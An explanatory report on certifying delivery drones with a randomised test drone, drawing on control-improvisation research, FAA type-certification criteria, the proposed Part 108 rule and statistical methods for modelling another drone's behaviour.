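# Using a test drone to certify a delivery drone: collision avoidance, coverage and variety requirements

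## What is the proposed test, and what does the test drone do?

Delivery drones carry parcels, mostly at low altitude and often out of sight of any operator. They share the air with helicopters, hobby aircraft and other drones, so a regulator approving a new model needs to know both whether it delivers and whether it keeps clear of other aircraft on the way. The rules for such flights are still changing. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the US aviation authority had until 7 December 2026 to issue its final rule on routine drone operations beyond the operator's sight.

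In 2021, four computer scientists at the University of California suggested testing a new drone by flying a second drone beside it, with the second drone's behaviour computed from a short list of requirements. They offered this as the motivating example for an algorithm, not as a draft procedure, and tried it only in software. The example is concrete enough to treat as a proposal, but a regulator who wanted to use it would have to settle much that it leaves open.

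### Four houses and two drones

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation*, imagine an agency that commands a new delivery drone to visit four houses over and over again. The delivery drone is the aircraft whose behaviour is under test (engineers say "the system under test"). The agency also flies a test drone, which delivers to the same four houses at the same time. How should the test drone fly? The answer comes as three requirements:

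1. The two drones never collide.
2. With probability at least 0.8, the test drone visits all four houses within 10 minutes.
3. The test drone does this as unpredictably as possible.

All of these requirements apply to the test drone, including the ten-minute limit, which is not a delivery target for the delivery drone. The agency wants to learn whether the delivery drone gets its packages to the houses while avoiding other drones. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues explain how to generate the traffic, but they give no pass mark for the delivery drone and no number of test flights, so the agency has to decide what counts as coping with the traffic.

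The test drone has to be unpredictable, even though regulators usually like tests they can repeat exactly. If it flew one fixed loop, the delivery drone would meet it in much the same place every time, and forty successful flights would provide little more evidence than one. This is a realistic worry because many methods for computing a controller from a list of requirements return a single controller that always takes the same path. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues want the test drone to vary its behaviour, with no bias towards any behaviour beyond what the requirements impose.

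### Runs, policies and constraints

A *run* is one test flight of fixed maximum length with both drones in the air. A *campaign* is the whole set of runs on which the agency bases its decision. Anyone can see from a single run whether the drones collided. But a single run cannot show a probability of 0.8 or be unpredictable by itself, because these are properties of the rule that generates the runs.

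That rule is the test drone's *policy*, which gives the probability of each next move based on what has happened so far in the run, not just the present position. In a toy example from the 2021 paper, the test drone opens with move *a* or move *b*, each with probability one half. Both openings can lead to the same later position, where the drone then makes whichever of the two moves it did not open with.

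Computing a policy requires assumptions about the world in which it will operate. The *world model* supplies them in a simplified description of the layout of the space, the moves open to each aircraft, and how the delivery drone behaves (for instance, that it circles the houses in one direction and occasionally turns back at a house). Guarantees about the policy hold only within this model. "Never collide" means never in any run that the model allows, so a collision is still possible if the model is wrong. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists perfect models of the robot and its surroundings among the assumptions that do not hold in practice.

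A *hard constraint* must hold in every run the world model allows, and here it is that the drone never collides. A *soft constraint* must hold with at least a stated probability, and here it is that the drone reaches all four houses in time with probability at least 0.8. A *randomness constraint* governs how varied the policy's behaviour is across runs. The 2021 paper measures this by causal entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable each choice is to someone who has seen only the events up to that point. "As unpredictably as possible" has to mean as unpredictably as the other two constraints permit, since a drone that chose every move at random would seldom reach four houses in ten minutes.

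In their experiments, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues moved the ban on collisions from the hard constraint to the soft one for simplicity, so the policies they computed avoid crashes with a stated probability, not with certainty. Their method can also handle hard constraints, but a regulator would want to see that demonstrated.

Computing a policy that meets a hard, a soft and a randomness constraint together is called *control improvisation*, a name taken from music. In *Control Improvisation* (2014; conference proceedings 2015), Fremont, Donzé and colleagues started from programs that improvise on a jazz melody. The result has to obey the harmony (hard), usually resemble the tune without copying it (soft), and vary between performances (randomness). They saw the same needs in fuzz testing, where a program feeds software varied inputs to trigger bugs, and in the route of a patrolling robot.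 Their improviser produced its whole sequence without an opponent. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) added an opponent that moves in between, with the example of a surveillance drone flying near another drone. The 2021 version also allows for chance events, and it measures randomness by causal entropy instead of a cap on the probability of any single sequence. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (2022) extends the framework to randomised problems that the earlier definitions did not cover.

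A small example from Fremont, Donzé and colleagues shows how the constraints can conflict. The task is to produce variations on the string 001. The hard constraint requires three binary digits with no two 1s in a row, which leaves 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft constraint favours strings that differ from 001 in at most one digit, and of these five only 000, 001 and 101 do. The randomness constraint is that no string may come up more than a quarter of the time. If every output must satisfy the soft constraint, the problem has no solution, because three strings at a quarter each add up to only three quarters. If the soft constraint may fail a quarter of the time, drawing evenly from those three strings and 100 works. An agency that set its coverage requirement too high could likewise be left with too few acceptable flights to vary among.

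### From a map to a sequence of moves

To turn a drone's continuous flight into a string of symbols, Fremont and Seshia lay a 7 × 7 grid over the map. A route is then a word made up of the four directions of movement, so flying two cells north and one east is "north, north, east". Their surveillance drone has to visit four marked cells within 30 moves without colliding with the other drone. Their world model assumes that the other drone never enters five central cells, which include the four targets. Without an assumption like this, the other drone could stay on a target forever, and no policy could visit that cell without a collision.

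The 2021 experiments use grids with sides of four to seven cells. The two drones take turns, one move by each counts as one time step, and a run lasts between 6 and 18 steps. On the 7 × 7 grid, with columns and rows counted from zero, the test drone starts in the bottom left corner at (0, 0). The houses are at (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (4, 4), and the delivery drone starts at the top right house, (4, 4). If the test drone moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right, it needs at least ten moves to visit all the houses: four to reach (2, 2), then two for each of the others. Only twelve routes are that short, because there are six shortest ways to the first house and two directions round the square. The delivery drone may block some of them. A limit of 18 steps leaves eight spare moves, and most of the variety has to come from those.

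The grid is coarse in time as well as in space. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues don't specify how long a step lasts, but if 18 steps covered the scenario's ten minutes, each would last about 33 seconds.

There are other ways to record a flight. In an example from Tumova and colleagues, a robot moves around a floor plan with a lab, a kitchen and a few other rooms. The record gains an entry whenever the list of true statements about the robot's position changes, so a trip from the charging station to the kitchen is recorded as "lab, charger, wifi", then "lab, wifi", then "kitchen, wifi". Another option is to record the position at fixed intervals. The choice affects what a requirement can mention, because the sequence omits anything that happens inside one cell or between two readings.

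### What "adversarial" means here

Fremont and Seshia describe the other drone in their example as potentially adversarial. "Adversarial" has at least three meanings in work on testing, and a reader who assumes the wrong one will misunderstand what the test drone is for.

An adversary is often a tester that tries to cause a failure. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), the adversary picks disturbances in the environment to make the system violate a safety property. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chase on a grid. The system under test always steps away from its pursuer, and fails if the pursuer gets within a set distance. Three moves up and two to the left are enough to trap it in a corner. The paper also limits the pursuer's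 speed, because a pursuer that could jump straight onto its target would cause a failure every time without revealing anything. A drone-testing contest that has run since 2024, and is the case study in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), asks entrants to place obstacles in a simulated drone's way. It scores them on how close the drone comes to an obstacle and on how diverse their test cases are.

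In aviation, the worry is more often an aircraft that doesn't cooperate. It may not broadcast its position, or its pilot may not have noticed the drone. Such an aircraft can kill people even though it isn't trying to hit anyone. Engineers build *detect and avoid* (DAA) for these encounters, the equipment and software that a drone uses to notice other aircraft and keep clear of them. Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, work on such a system at Amazon Prime Air. They predict the other aircraft's path by assuming that it flies straight at constant speed.

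By mathematical convention, an imaginary opponent makes any choice that a world model leaves open, and always picks whatever is worst for the plan. This implies nothing about anyone's real intentions. A plan that works against this opponent will work in every other case the model allows. Tumova and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which an adversarial player makes the open choices, while chance, which has known odds and no preferences, counts as half a player.

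The 2021 paper uses this worst-case sense, with the delivery drone as the opponent. The test drone's policy must meet its constraints whatever the delivery drone does within the world model, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the delivery drone acts to undermine either the test drone's coverage of the houses or its unpredictability. They make this assumption to get a guarantee, not to predict how the real aircraft would behave.

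The test drone delivers packages and stays out of the way of other aircraft. It does not try to cause failures, and it is not rewarded for near misses or for making the other aircraft deliver late. If a campaign exposes a weakness, it does so through varied but ordinary traffic. The test drone gives way more readily than the aircraft Callari and colleagues have in mind, which holds its course whatever the drone it encounters does.

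The terminology makes the drones' roles easier to confuse. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call the test drone "ego" and treat the delivery drone as part of the environment, whereas Qin and colleagues use "ego" for the system under test.

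## How do regulators test delivery drones today?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already certifies delivery drones by flight test. Its method, like the 2021 proposal, is based mainly on what a drone does in the air and gives little weight to how engineers wrote its software. But the FAA's published criteria would allow a drone to complete all its test hours with no other aircraft nearby.

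### Hours without a failure

A *type certificate* approves an aircraft's design. Permission to fly a particular route is a separate decision. The FAA has been setting the certification conditions for small drones model by model. Its conditions for the Wingcopter 198, published in the Federal Register with responses to fifteen commenters, took effect in April 2022. The 198 is a delivery drone that weighs up to 53 pounds with its load and cruises at up to 70 knots. Wingcopter expects it to fly over people, out of the pilot's sight and no higher than 400 feet, with up to twenty drones per pilot.

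Wingcopter has to show by flight test that the drone is durable and reliable, without any failure that causes loss of flight, loss of control, loss of containment (the drone leaving its permitted area), or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. When one commenter asked what percentage of failures the FAA would accept, the FAA replied that no percentage was acceptable. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked that one failure not automatically restart the count if the company could find the cause and show that it had fixed it. The FAA did not commit to this. It answered that it wanted flight hours to be accumulated successfully and did not intend to require analysis as well.

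Once a drone begins these tests, every flight it makes goes into the report, so a company can't leave out flights that went badly. The flights must cover a range of distances, durations, loads, winds and temperatures, including the worst combinations of these, and a mix of routes that represents the planned service. A pilot of ordinary skill must be able to manage the flights.

The number of hours depends on where the drone will work. The applicant first describes the planned operation, including the weather, the type of airspace and how congested the area is. A drone that treats crops in the countryside will need fewer hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city. The FAA originally planned to tie the hours to population density, but decided that density was a poor guide to how many people are under the flight path. A city route may follow a greenway with few people on it, while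 an industrial district where hardly anyone lives may be crowded during business hours.

The published criteria do not include the number of hours the Wingcopter has to fly, because the FAA settles how each applicant may show compliance in a separate procedure, the issue paper process. This omission is awkward because a longer failure-free record is stronger evidence.

Matternet's M2 became the first non-military drone to receive a US type certificate in September 2022, after an evaluation that took four years, according to Matternet (2022). Ball (2020) reported in *Matternet Achieves FAA UAS Type Certification Milestone* that the FAA had cleared the M2 to begin durability and reliability testing in May 2020, so the test flights and any remaining steps took up to 28 months. Wing applied for its 15-pound Hummingbird in September 2018, but the FAA didn't publish criteria for that drone until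 January 2024 (FAA, 2024). The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* also lists models from Flytrex, Percepto, Airobotics and Insitu. Published criteria settle only what the applicant will have to demonstrate, so a listed drone is not necessarily certified.

Drones can also fly under exemptions and waivers, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a patchwork. (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight", and UAS for "unmanned aircraft system".) To get one, the applicant argues that the operation would not adversely affect safety, or would be as safe as one that followed the rule, according to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026). That standard does not itself require a series of test flights.

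### What the criteria require around other aircraft

The FAA defines *loss of flight* as a drone's inability to complete its flight as planned, up to and including the planned landing. The definition covers flying into the ground or an obstacle "or any other collision", so a drone that hit another drone would fail. The criteria therefore already cover both whether the drone finishes its journey and whether it hits anything on the way, which are the two things the agency in the four-house scenario wants to know. If two aircraft come closer than a stated distance without touching (a *loss of separation*) and both carry on as planned, this does not count as any of the four failures.

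A ban on collisions is also easy to satisfy when nothing else is flying. The FAA lists thirteen conditions that the tests must cover, from wind to centre of gravity, but traffic isn't one of them. The closest is the number of drones per pilot. Wingcopter has to test at the highest ratio it wants approved, which could put twenty of its drones in the air at once. This tests whether one pilot can manage them all, and the criteria don't require the drones' paths to cross.

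Some tests of particular functions do concern other aircraft. D&R.310(a)(4) requires every applicant to demonstrate that the pilot can re-route the drone in flight, which the FAA explains is for avoiding a "dynamic hazard", such as another aircraft. D&R.310(b)(5) requires an applicant to demonstrate that the drone can detect and avoid other aircraft and obstacles only if the applicant asks the FAA to approve that capability, so a company that fits no collision-avoidance equipment skips this test.

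The compulsory test therefore checks whether a person can redirect the drone, and that person has to know about the hazard in time. Honeywell asked the FAA to let an automatic system re-route the drone instead. The FAA refused because the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight. In the four-house scenario, the delivery drone has to avoid the other drone on its own, so the optional provision is the relevant one. Even for that provision, the criteria don't specify how many encounters the drone must survive, what kind of aircraft it should meet, or how much distance it should keep.

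The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked the FAA to make detect and avoid compulsory. It also argued that people in crewed aircraft do not easily see most drones. A helicopter company wanted proof that the drone would steer itself away from crewed aircraft, whether or not those aircraft carried a transponder. The Small UAV Coalition asked for standards for collision-avoidance technology. It thought the draft criteria would not be enough to satisfy the existing duty to see and avoid other aircraft.

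The FAA rejected them all. It said that it already required the drone to be re-routable, and that it would not prescribe a collision-avoidance system because there are several ways to reduce the risk of a collision. For the Wingcopter, it relied chiefly on operating limits, such as where the drone may fly, in which class of airspace, and how congested the area may be.

Those limits are a reasonable way to keep a small drone away from helicopters and light aircraft, but they seem less suited to the traffic in the four-house scenario. If two delivery companies have permission to serve the same streets, limiting where each may fly does not keep their drones apart.

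### Part 108: the manufacturer declares compliance

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general set of rules for drones that fly at low altitude beyond the operator's sight (FAA, 2025). The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a process of *airworthiness acceptance*, which would replace the traditional airworthiness certificate for these drones. Manufacturers would develop and test their drones against industry-agreed standards and work out each model's operating limits. According to FlightGlobal, they would then submit a declaration of compliance, which the FAA would have to approve.

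Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a training company, describes developmental tests followed by at least 150 flight hours of function and reliability testing. If each flight lasted ten minutes, like a run in the four-house scenario, 150 hours would take 900 flights. Manufacturers would also have to inspect and test the drones they produce, keep flight data for at least two years, and open their facilities and records to the FAA on request.

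In the scheme the 2021 paper describes, the regulator commands the delivery drone and flies its own test drone. Under Part 108, by contrast, the manufacturer would do the flying, and the FAA would mostly judge the standards and the evidence. A test drone could still be used, but probably as part of an industry standard, with the manufacturer or a hired laboratory operating it.

### Keeping drones apart by planning

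Part 108 would rely heavily on planning to keep drones away from each other. Operators would use *automated data service providers*, companies that the FAA approves and regulates, though an operator could also act as its own provider. Pilot Institute explains that an operator would share its *operational intent* for each flight, a set of connected blocks of airspace with start and end times. Sharing these plans would reveal any overlap between two drones' blocks, so one of the operators could change its route or timing. This is called *strategic deconfliction*. *Conformance monitoring* then checks in real time whether each drone is keeping to its plan.

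According to *FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, TTP's account of the proposal, planning flights to avoid conflicts (strategic deconfliction) loses much of its benefit without checks that drones follow their plans (conformance monitoring). It also reports that unreliable radio links between drone and operator can limit both.

The requirements would depend partly on how many people are nearby. Pilot Institute sets out five categories:

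| Category | People nearby | Added requirement concerning other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than a mile from any group of 10 or more | None |
| 2 | Within a mile of 10 or more | None |
| 3 | Within a mile of 25 or more | Strategic deconfliction by an approved method |
| 4 | Within half a mile of 100 or more | As for Category 3 |
| 5 | Within half a mile of 2,500 or more | As for Category 4, plus automatic avoidance of aircraft that do not broadcast their position |

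An ordinary delivery permit would cover up to 100 drones weighing up to 55 pounds each, in areas no busier than Category 3. A suburban delivery fleet would therefore usually have to deconflict its flights in advance, while a rural one might not. FlightGlobal reports that operators in controlled airspace would need both deconfliction and conformance monitoring.

If this system worked as intended, it would prevent the meetings that the four-house test depends on. Two drones that visit the same four houses during the same ten minutes have overlapping plans, unless they divide the airspace into small blocks and keep to a timetable. A test drone that chose its route at random could not commit to a timetable. It could declare one large block around all four houses for the whole run, but this would conflict with the plans of every delivery drone in the area.

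The test would still be useful because it would examine what happens when planning fails or does not apply. A drone may drift off its plan, a data service may go down, or two operators may be flying where the rule requires no deconfliction. The delivery drone then has to avoid the other aircraft in flight. To test this backup, an agency would have to suspend strategic deconfliction, and it should report the results as evidence about the backup, not about ordinary service.

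### Which aircraft must the drone detect?

According to the FAA's fact sheet, drones would also have technology to automatically detect and avoid "other cooperating aircraft." The FAA's later notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), defines a non-cooperative aircraft as one not broadcasting its location through ADS-B Out, the radio system that many crewed aircraft use, or through an approved alternative device. Drones would have to detect and avoid non-cooperative aircraft only in Category 5 areas and in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports.

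It is unclear how these rules apply to other drones. Part 108 drones would broadcast Remote ID, a kind of digital number plate that is separate from ADS-B. On a literal reading, a drone that broadcast only Remote ID would be non-cooperative, and in most places another drone would have no duty to detect it. Strategic deconfliction would then be the main protection between the two, and below Category 3 there might not be any strategic deconfliction. The final text could settle this either way.

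The rules on crewed aircraft have drawn far more argument. Under the proposal, drones would give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, to any aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and to all crewed aircraft in the busiest areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting would have to give way to the drone. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received discussed this change. Many objected that crewed aircraft could not practically yield to drones. Others complained that the detect-and-avoid requirements would demand prohibitively expensive technology without adequate proof that it improves safety. The FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days in January 2026 to ask about position-broadcasting devices.

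VAI's *Part 108* summarises the position of a group of crewed-aviation organisations. They want crewed aircraft always to have right of way and every drone to carry detect-and-avoid technology, with rules that adequately define what the technology must be able to do. Any test of that technology would need the same definition, since a tester cannot judge how well a drone avoided an aircraft without knowing how far away it should have stayed.

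The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the rule's substance was not yet public. AVweb's article on the approaching December deadline described the rule as still under review, so the final requirements on testing and separation may differ from those proposed. AVweb also mentions a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, which identified gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. That finding supports the pilots' worry that the FAA has left too much about collision avoidance open, but it does not directly concern encounters between two drones.

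### Europe and Canada

European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which starts from the planned operation rather than the aircraft's design. It considers the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and requires safeguards in proportion to those risks. An operator can reduce the initial risk by changing how it flies, for example by choosing a route over fewer people.

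The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked the FAA how the Wingcopter's test hours fitted with this approach. The FAA declined to make the comparison, saying that SORA leads to approval of an operation, while its own criteria lead to approval of a design. This difference matters for the four-house test because evidence that a drone copes with one kind of traffic in one place can help justify flying there, but a type certificate requires evidence that carries over to other places within the drone's operating limits. In TTP's view, Part 108 would bring the US closer to the European method, since it too would match safeguards to risks on the ground and in the air.

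EASA also has its own certification requirements for light drones, and its comments on the Wingcopter suggest that it wants to see more of the engineering. It recommended that applicants follow a structured development process for critical software. The FAA thought this was too detailed because it planned to test the aircraft as a whole. EASA also observed that a long series of test flights would limit changes to the drone's configuration. Any campaign with a test drone would have the same problem. If the manufacturer updates the avoidance software halfway through, the earlier runs will have tested a different version of the delivery drone.

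Transport Canada has published a circular on safety assurance for remotely piloted aircraft. A drone research alliance from the north-eastern United States praised it for recognising industry standards and urged the FAA to do the same. The FAA replied that the circular, like SORA, dealt with approving operations, but the agency invited standards bodies to develop ways of showing compliance and submit them for acceptance.

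### Room for a second drone

Using a test drone to certify a delivery drone is still a research proposal. Neither the Wingcopter criteria nor the FAA's outline of Part 108 requires a regulator to fly a second drone beside the one it is testing, let alone one that follows a computed, randomised policy.

A test drone would be easiest to introduce in the optional detect-and-avoid demonstration under D&R.310(b)(5). The applicant has to show that its drone avoids other aircraft, so the demonstration needs another aircraft, real or simulated, and the criteria do not specify how that aircraft must behave. A standards body could specify a test drone that makes varied deliveries and submit the procedure to the FAA as a means of compliance. But a company that did not seek detect-and-avoid approval would never face the test, and the procedure would still need a pass mark.

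The FAA could also add traffic to the reliability hours. It already requires a representative mix of routes, and for a drone bound for a busy delivery area it could also require a representative mix of encounters. This would be a bigger change, because every applicant would have to show that its drone copes with traffic, whatever equipment it carried. It would also make the rule against failures harsher. A drone that gave up a delivery and made an unplanned landing outside its recovery area to avoid the test drone would fail, even if landing was the safest option.

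Part 108 as proposed would make such trials easier to arrange. Manufacturers and accredited educational institutions could get a flight-test permit for drones that don't yet have airworthiness acceptance. The permit would apply only in Category 1 areas, more than a mile from any group of ten people, so the four houses would probably have to be markers in a field. Another possibility is a waiver under Section 927 of the FAA's 2024 funding law. According to Mondaq, the FAA has had a policy for granting these waivers since April 2026, and closed testing environments are among the intended uses.

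## What must the test drone assume about the delivery drone?

Suppose the test drone is about to fly to a house while the delivery drone is two cells away. Whether this is safe depends on where the delivery drone can move next, and the chance of finishing the round in time depends on how likely each of those moves is. A program that computes the test drone's policy therefore needs a world model that includes the delivery drone as well as the map.

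The agency wants to find out how the delivery drone behaves near another aircraft, but it has to describe that behaviour before it can compute the test. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues discuss three possible descriptions. In all three, the delivery drone goes round the four houses clockwise or anticlockwise, but each makes a different assumption about when the drone turns back.

### Three models of one drone

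The most general of these models is a *stochastic game*. It has a finite set of states, the moves available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each move. The test drone chooses the move in some states and the delivery drone in the others. For the four houses, a state must include both drones' positions, the delivery drone's direction of travel, the houses the test drone has already visited, and the number of steps left.

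If the delivery drone may turn round at any time, the model is a *two-player game*, which is a stochastic game where each move leads to exactly one next state. The agency therefore doesn't have to estimate any probabilities.

If the delivery drone turns round with a fixed probability *p* whenever it reaches a house, and never anywhere else, the model is a *Markov decision process*. Only the test drone makes decisions in this model, because the delivery drone's turns are random.

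The full stochastic game suits an agency that knows only roughly how often the delivery drone turns. The agency gives an interval for the probability, such as 1/100 to 1/50, and the true value may vary within it from one situation to another. The imaginary worst-case opponent picks a value from the interval, and the drone then turns with that probability. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) describes the same technique for a single agent with uncertain odds, where the opponent is usually called "nature". The model only needs to include the two ends of the interval as the opponent's moves, because the opponent can produce any value in between by choosing randomly between them.

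The opponent could pick one value and keep it for the whole run, or pick again at every visit. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the choice makes no difference to an agent maximising a reward, provided the intervals are independent of each other. This result may not apply to the test drone, which also has to be unpredictable.

### What too much freedom does to the test

The two-player game assumes least about the delivery drone, which an agency might prefer, but this makes the test worse. For example, suppose the delivery drone starts at a house and moves one cell per step around the loop of eight cells that joins the houses. If it can turn at any time, after four moves it could be at any of the four houses, but if it can turn only at houses, it would be either back where it started or at the house diagonally opposite.

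If the delivery drone can turn anywhere, the test drone can never safely end its move in a cell next to it on the loop, even directly behind it, because the delivery drone could turn and fly into it. A delivery drone that shuttled between one house and the neighbouring cell would keep the test drone out of that house for the whole run, so no policy could guarantee both avoiding collisions and covering all four houses. If the delivery drone can turn only at houses, the test drone can enter a house as soon as the delivery drone has left, since the delivery drone has to reach the next house before it can come back.

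Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues expect a model this permissive to produce a bad set of tests. The test drone must guard against every possible motion by the delivery drone, even very unlikely ones, so it has few safe options and its flights become alike. It also avoids the close encounters that the agency most wants to see.

Assigning probabilities to the delivery drone's turns helps little while the ban on collisions is a hard constraint, because the test drone must allow for a turn that happens once in a hundred visits just as it would for a common one. The test drone can fly closer if it assumes that the delivery drone never turns between houses. Rare turns matter less only if the ban is a soft constraint, as it was in the 2021 experiments.

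### Two turns in a hundred visits

Suppose the agency has watched the delivery drone arrive at a house 100 times and seen it turn back twice. The obvious estimate of *p* is 2%. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval from 0.24% to 7.0%. If *p* were 0.24%, the chance of seeing it turn back two or more times would be 2.5%, as would the chance of seeing it turn back two or fewer times if *p* were 7.0%.

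This interval is 6.8 percentage points wide. The one that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used in their experiments, from 1/100 to 1/50, is one point wide. On the eight-cell loop, an 18-step run takes the delivery drone to nine houses, so the difference has a large effect on how often the test drone will meet a turn:

| Probability of turning at a house | Where the figure comes from | Chance of at least one turn in nine visits |
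|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | Lower end of the interval from 100 visits | 2% |
| 1% | Lower end in the 2021 experiments | 9% |
| 2% | Point estimate; upper end in the 2021 experiments | 17% |
| 7.0% | Upper end of the interval from 100 visits | 48% |

An agency that treated 2% as exact would plan for a turn in about one run in six. But the data are also compatible with a drone that turns in almost half of its runs, and the test drone might miss its coverage target against that drone. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the precision of an estimate for a rare event should be judged relative to the probability itself. By that standard, 100 visits give a very imprecise estimate, because the upper end of the interval is 29 times the lower end. In the 2021 experiments, the upper end was twice the lower end.

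If the drone turned at about 1.5% of visits, the agency would need well over 2,000 visits to get an interval one percentage point wide. That would take more than 250 runs before the real test begins. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that collecting enough flights to be confident of the probabilities would defeat the purpose of the test, which is why they support intervals.

Experiments suggest that the choice between a point estimate and an interval matters. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimated models from samples of simulated tasks, including versions of Pac-Man. They used each model to compute a *shield*, a program that blocks an agent's riskier actions to keep it safe with a required probability. Shields computed from point estimates often missed the requirement when samples were small or moderate.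 Shields computed from intervals met it, but with little data they were overcautious, and sometimes the intervals were too wide for any shield to exist. Each safety check used only 15 episodes, but there is also a proof that a shield computed from intervals is safe if the intervals contain the true probabilities.

### Learning the model from flight logs

The simplest way to learn a model of the delivery drone is to count how often each situation arose in the logs and what the drone did next. The agency then puts a confidence interval around each proportion. To be 95% confident that all the intervals contain the true probabilities, it has to make each one wider than it would be alone. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) explain in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* that the usual method is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the probabilities being estimated.

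The number of visits required grows quickly when the agency estimates each house separately. If it split the 100 visits evenly among the four houses, a house where the drone never turned could still have a turning probability as high as 18%. If the agency has good reason to believe the probability is the same at all four houses, it can pool the visits and go back to a single interval. Schnitzer and colleagues extend this idea to probabilities that differ but have a common cause. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of a command getting through varies with the rover's position but always depends on the same two channel reliabilities, so data from one position narrow the estimates for others.

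Flying until the interval looks narrow enough invalidates the guarantee, because an ordinary interval is valid only for a number of samples chosen in advance. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, and they found the mistake in most earlier work on learning such models. They instead use *confidence sequences*, intervals that remain valid however often one looks at the data. Their tool needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

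Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also suggest *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method infers a reward function from the observed behaviour rather than counting moves. The function gives each move in each state a score, and is chosen so that the observed behaviour would score highly. It can also predict what the drone will do in situations that aren't in the logs. But several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the stronger result that two reward functions can be indistinguishable in the environment where the data came from, yet differ by any amount wherever a new environment works differently.

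Logs of solo flights have much the same weakness. A drone that gives way to other aircraft and a drone that never does can leave identical logs if they always fly alone. The flight data that manufacturers would keep under Part 108 might not help much, because strategic deconfliction is meant to prevent close encounters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. For a delivery drone, one of those environments would presumably have to contain traffic. *RAPID* (2025), which trains a drone to navigate by camera, called the use of inverse reinforcement learning for drones "still unexplored", so there is also little experience to draw on.

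### Where the data are thinnest

The turning probability may depend on whether the test drone is nearby. Suppose another aircraft was close by in only five of the 100 visits, and the delivery drone didn't turn in any of them. The 95% interval for its turning probability when another aircraft is close then runs from zero to 52%. The agency therefore knows least about close encounters, which it most needs to model. Such a wide interval also makes the test drone keep its distance, so further runs add little information about them.

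In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in simulation. They let an agent learn a task behind a shield, and regularly recomputed the shield from the data the agent had gathered. A cautious shield blocked some actions only because it had too little data about them, which stopped the agent from collecting more. In a task where they mapped the agent's movements, it kept to a few narrow paths. The estimates improved most slowly in a task about avoiding another aircraft, because that aircraft's random movement took longer to learn. Caution also didn't reliably make the agent safer in that task, because the shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found.

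Brorholt and colleagues' remedy was to let the agent ignore the shield when it explored, which it did on 5% of its moves. That is fine in a simulator, but with two real aircraft it would mean occasionally suspending the ban on collisions. An agency would do better to gather this part of the data by simulation, or by flying the real delivery drone against a simulated neighbour.

No number of observations can prove that a move never happens, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, so the list of possible moves can't come from data alone. Researchers usually assume either that they know the full list or that every possible move has at least some minimum probability, so that a long enough record would probably include it. For the ban on collisions, this list matters more than the width of any interval. If the delivery drone dodges the test drone by leaving the loop, it is doing what the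 agency hopes to see, but the model doesn't include that move, so the test drone's guarantee no longer applies.

The agency could add dodging to the list of moves and leave the delivery drone free to dodge whenever the test drone is close, while using estimated probabilities everywhere else. This follows the advice of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues to use probabilities where there are good data and free choice elsewhere. It would bring back some of the timidity, but only in close encounters, which are unfortunately the most important part of the test.

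### Sight, timing and space

All three models assume that the test drone always has both aircraft's exact positions. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues leave imperfect information to future work. A regulator can nearly meet this assumption by fitting trackers to both drones at its own test site. If the test drone had to rely on a camera, the model would need to include the camera's errors. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) puts Clopper–Pearson intervals around such errors.

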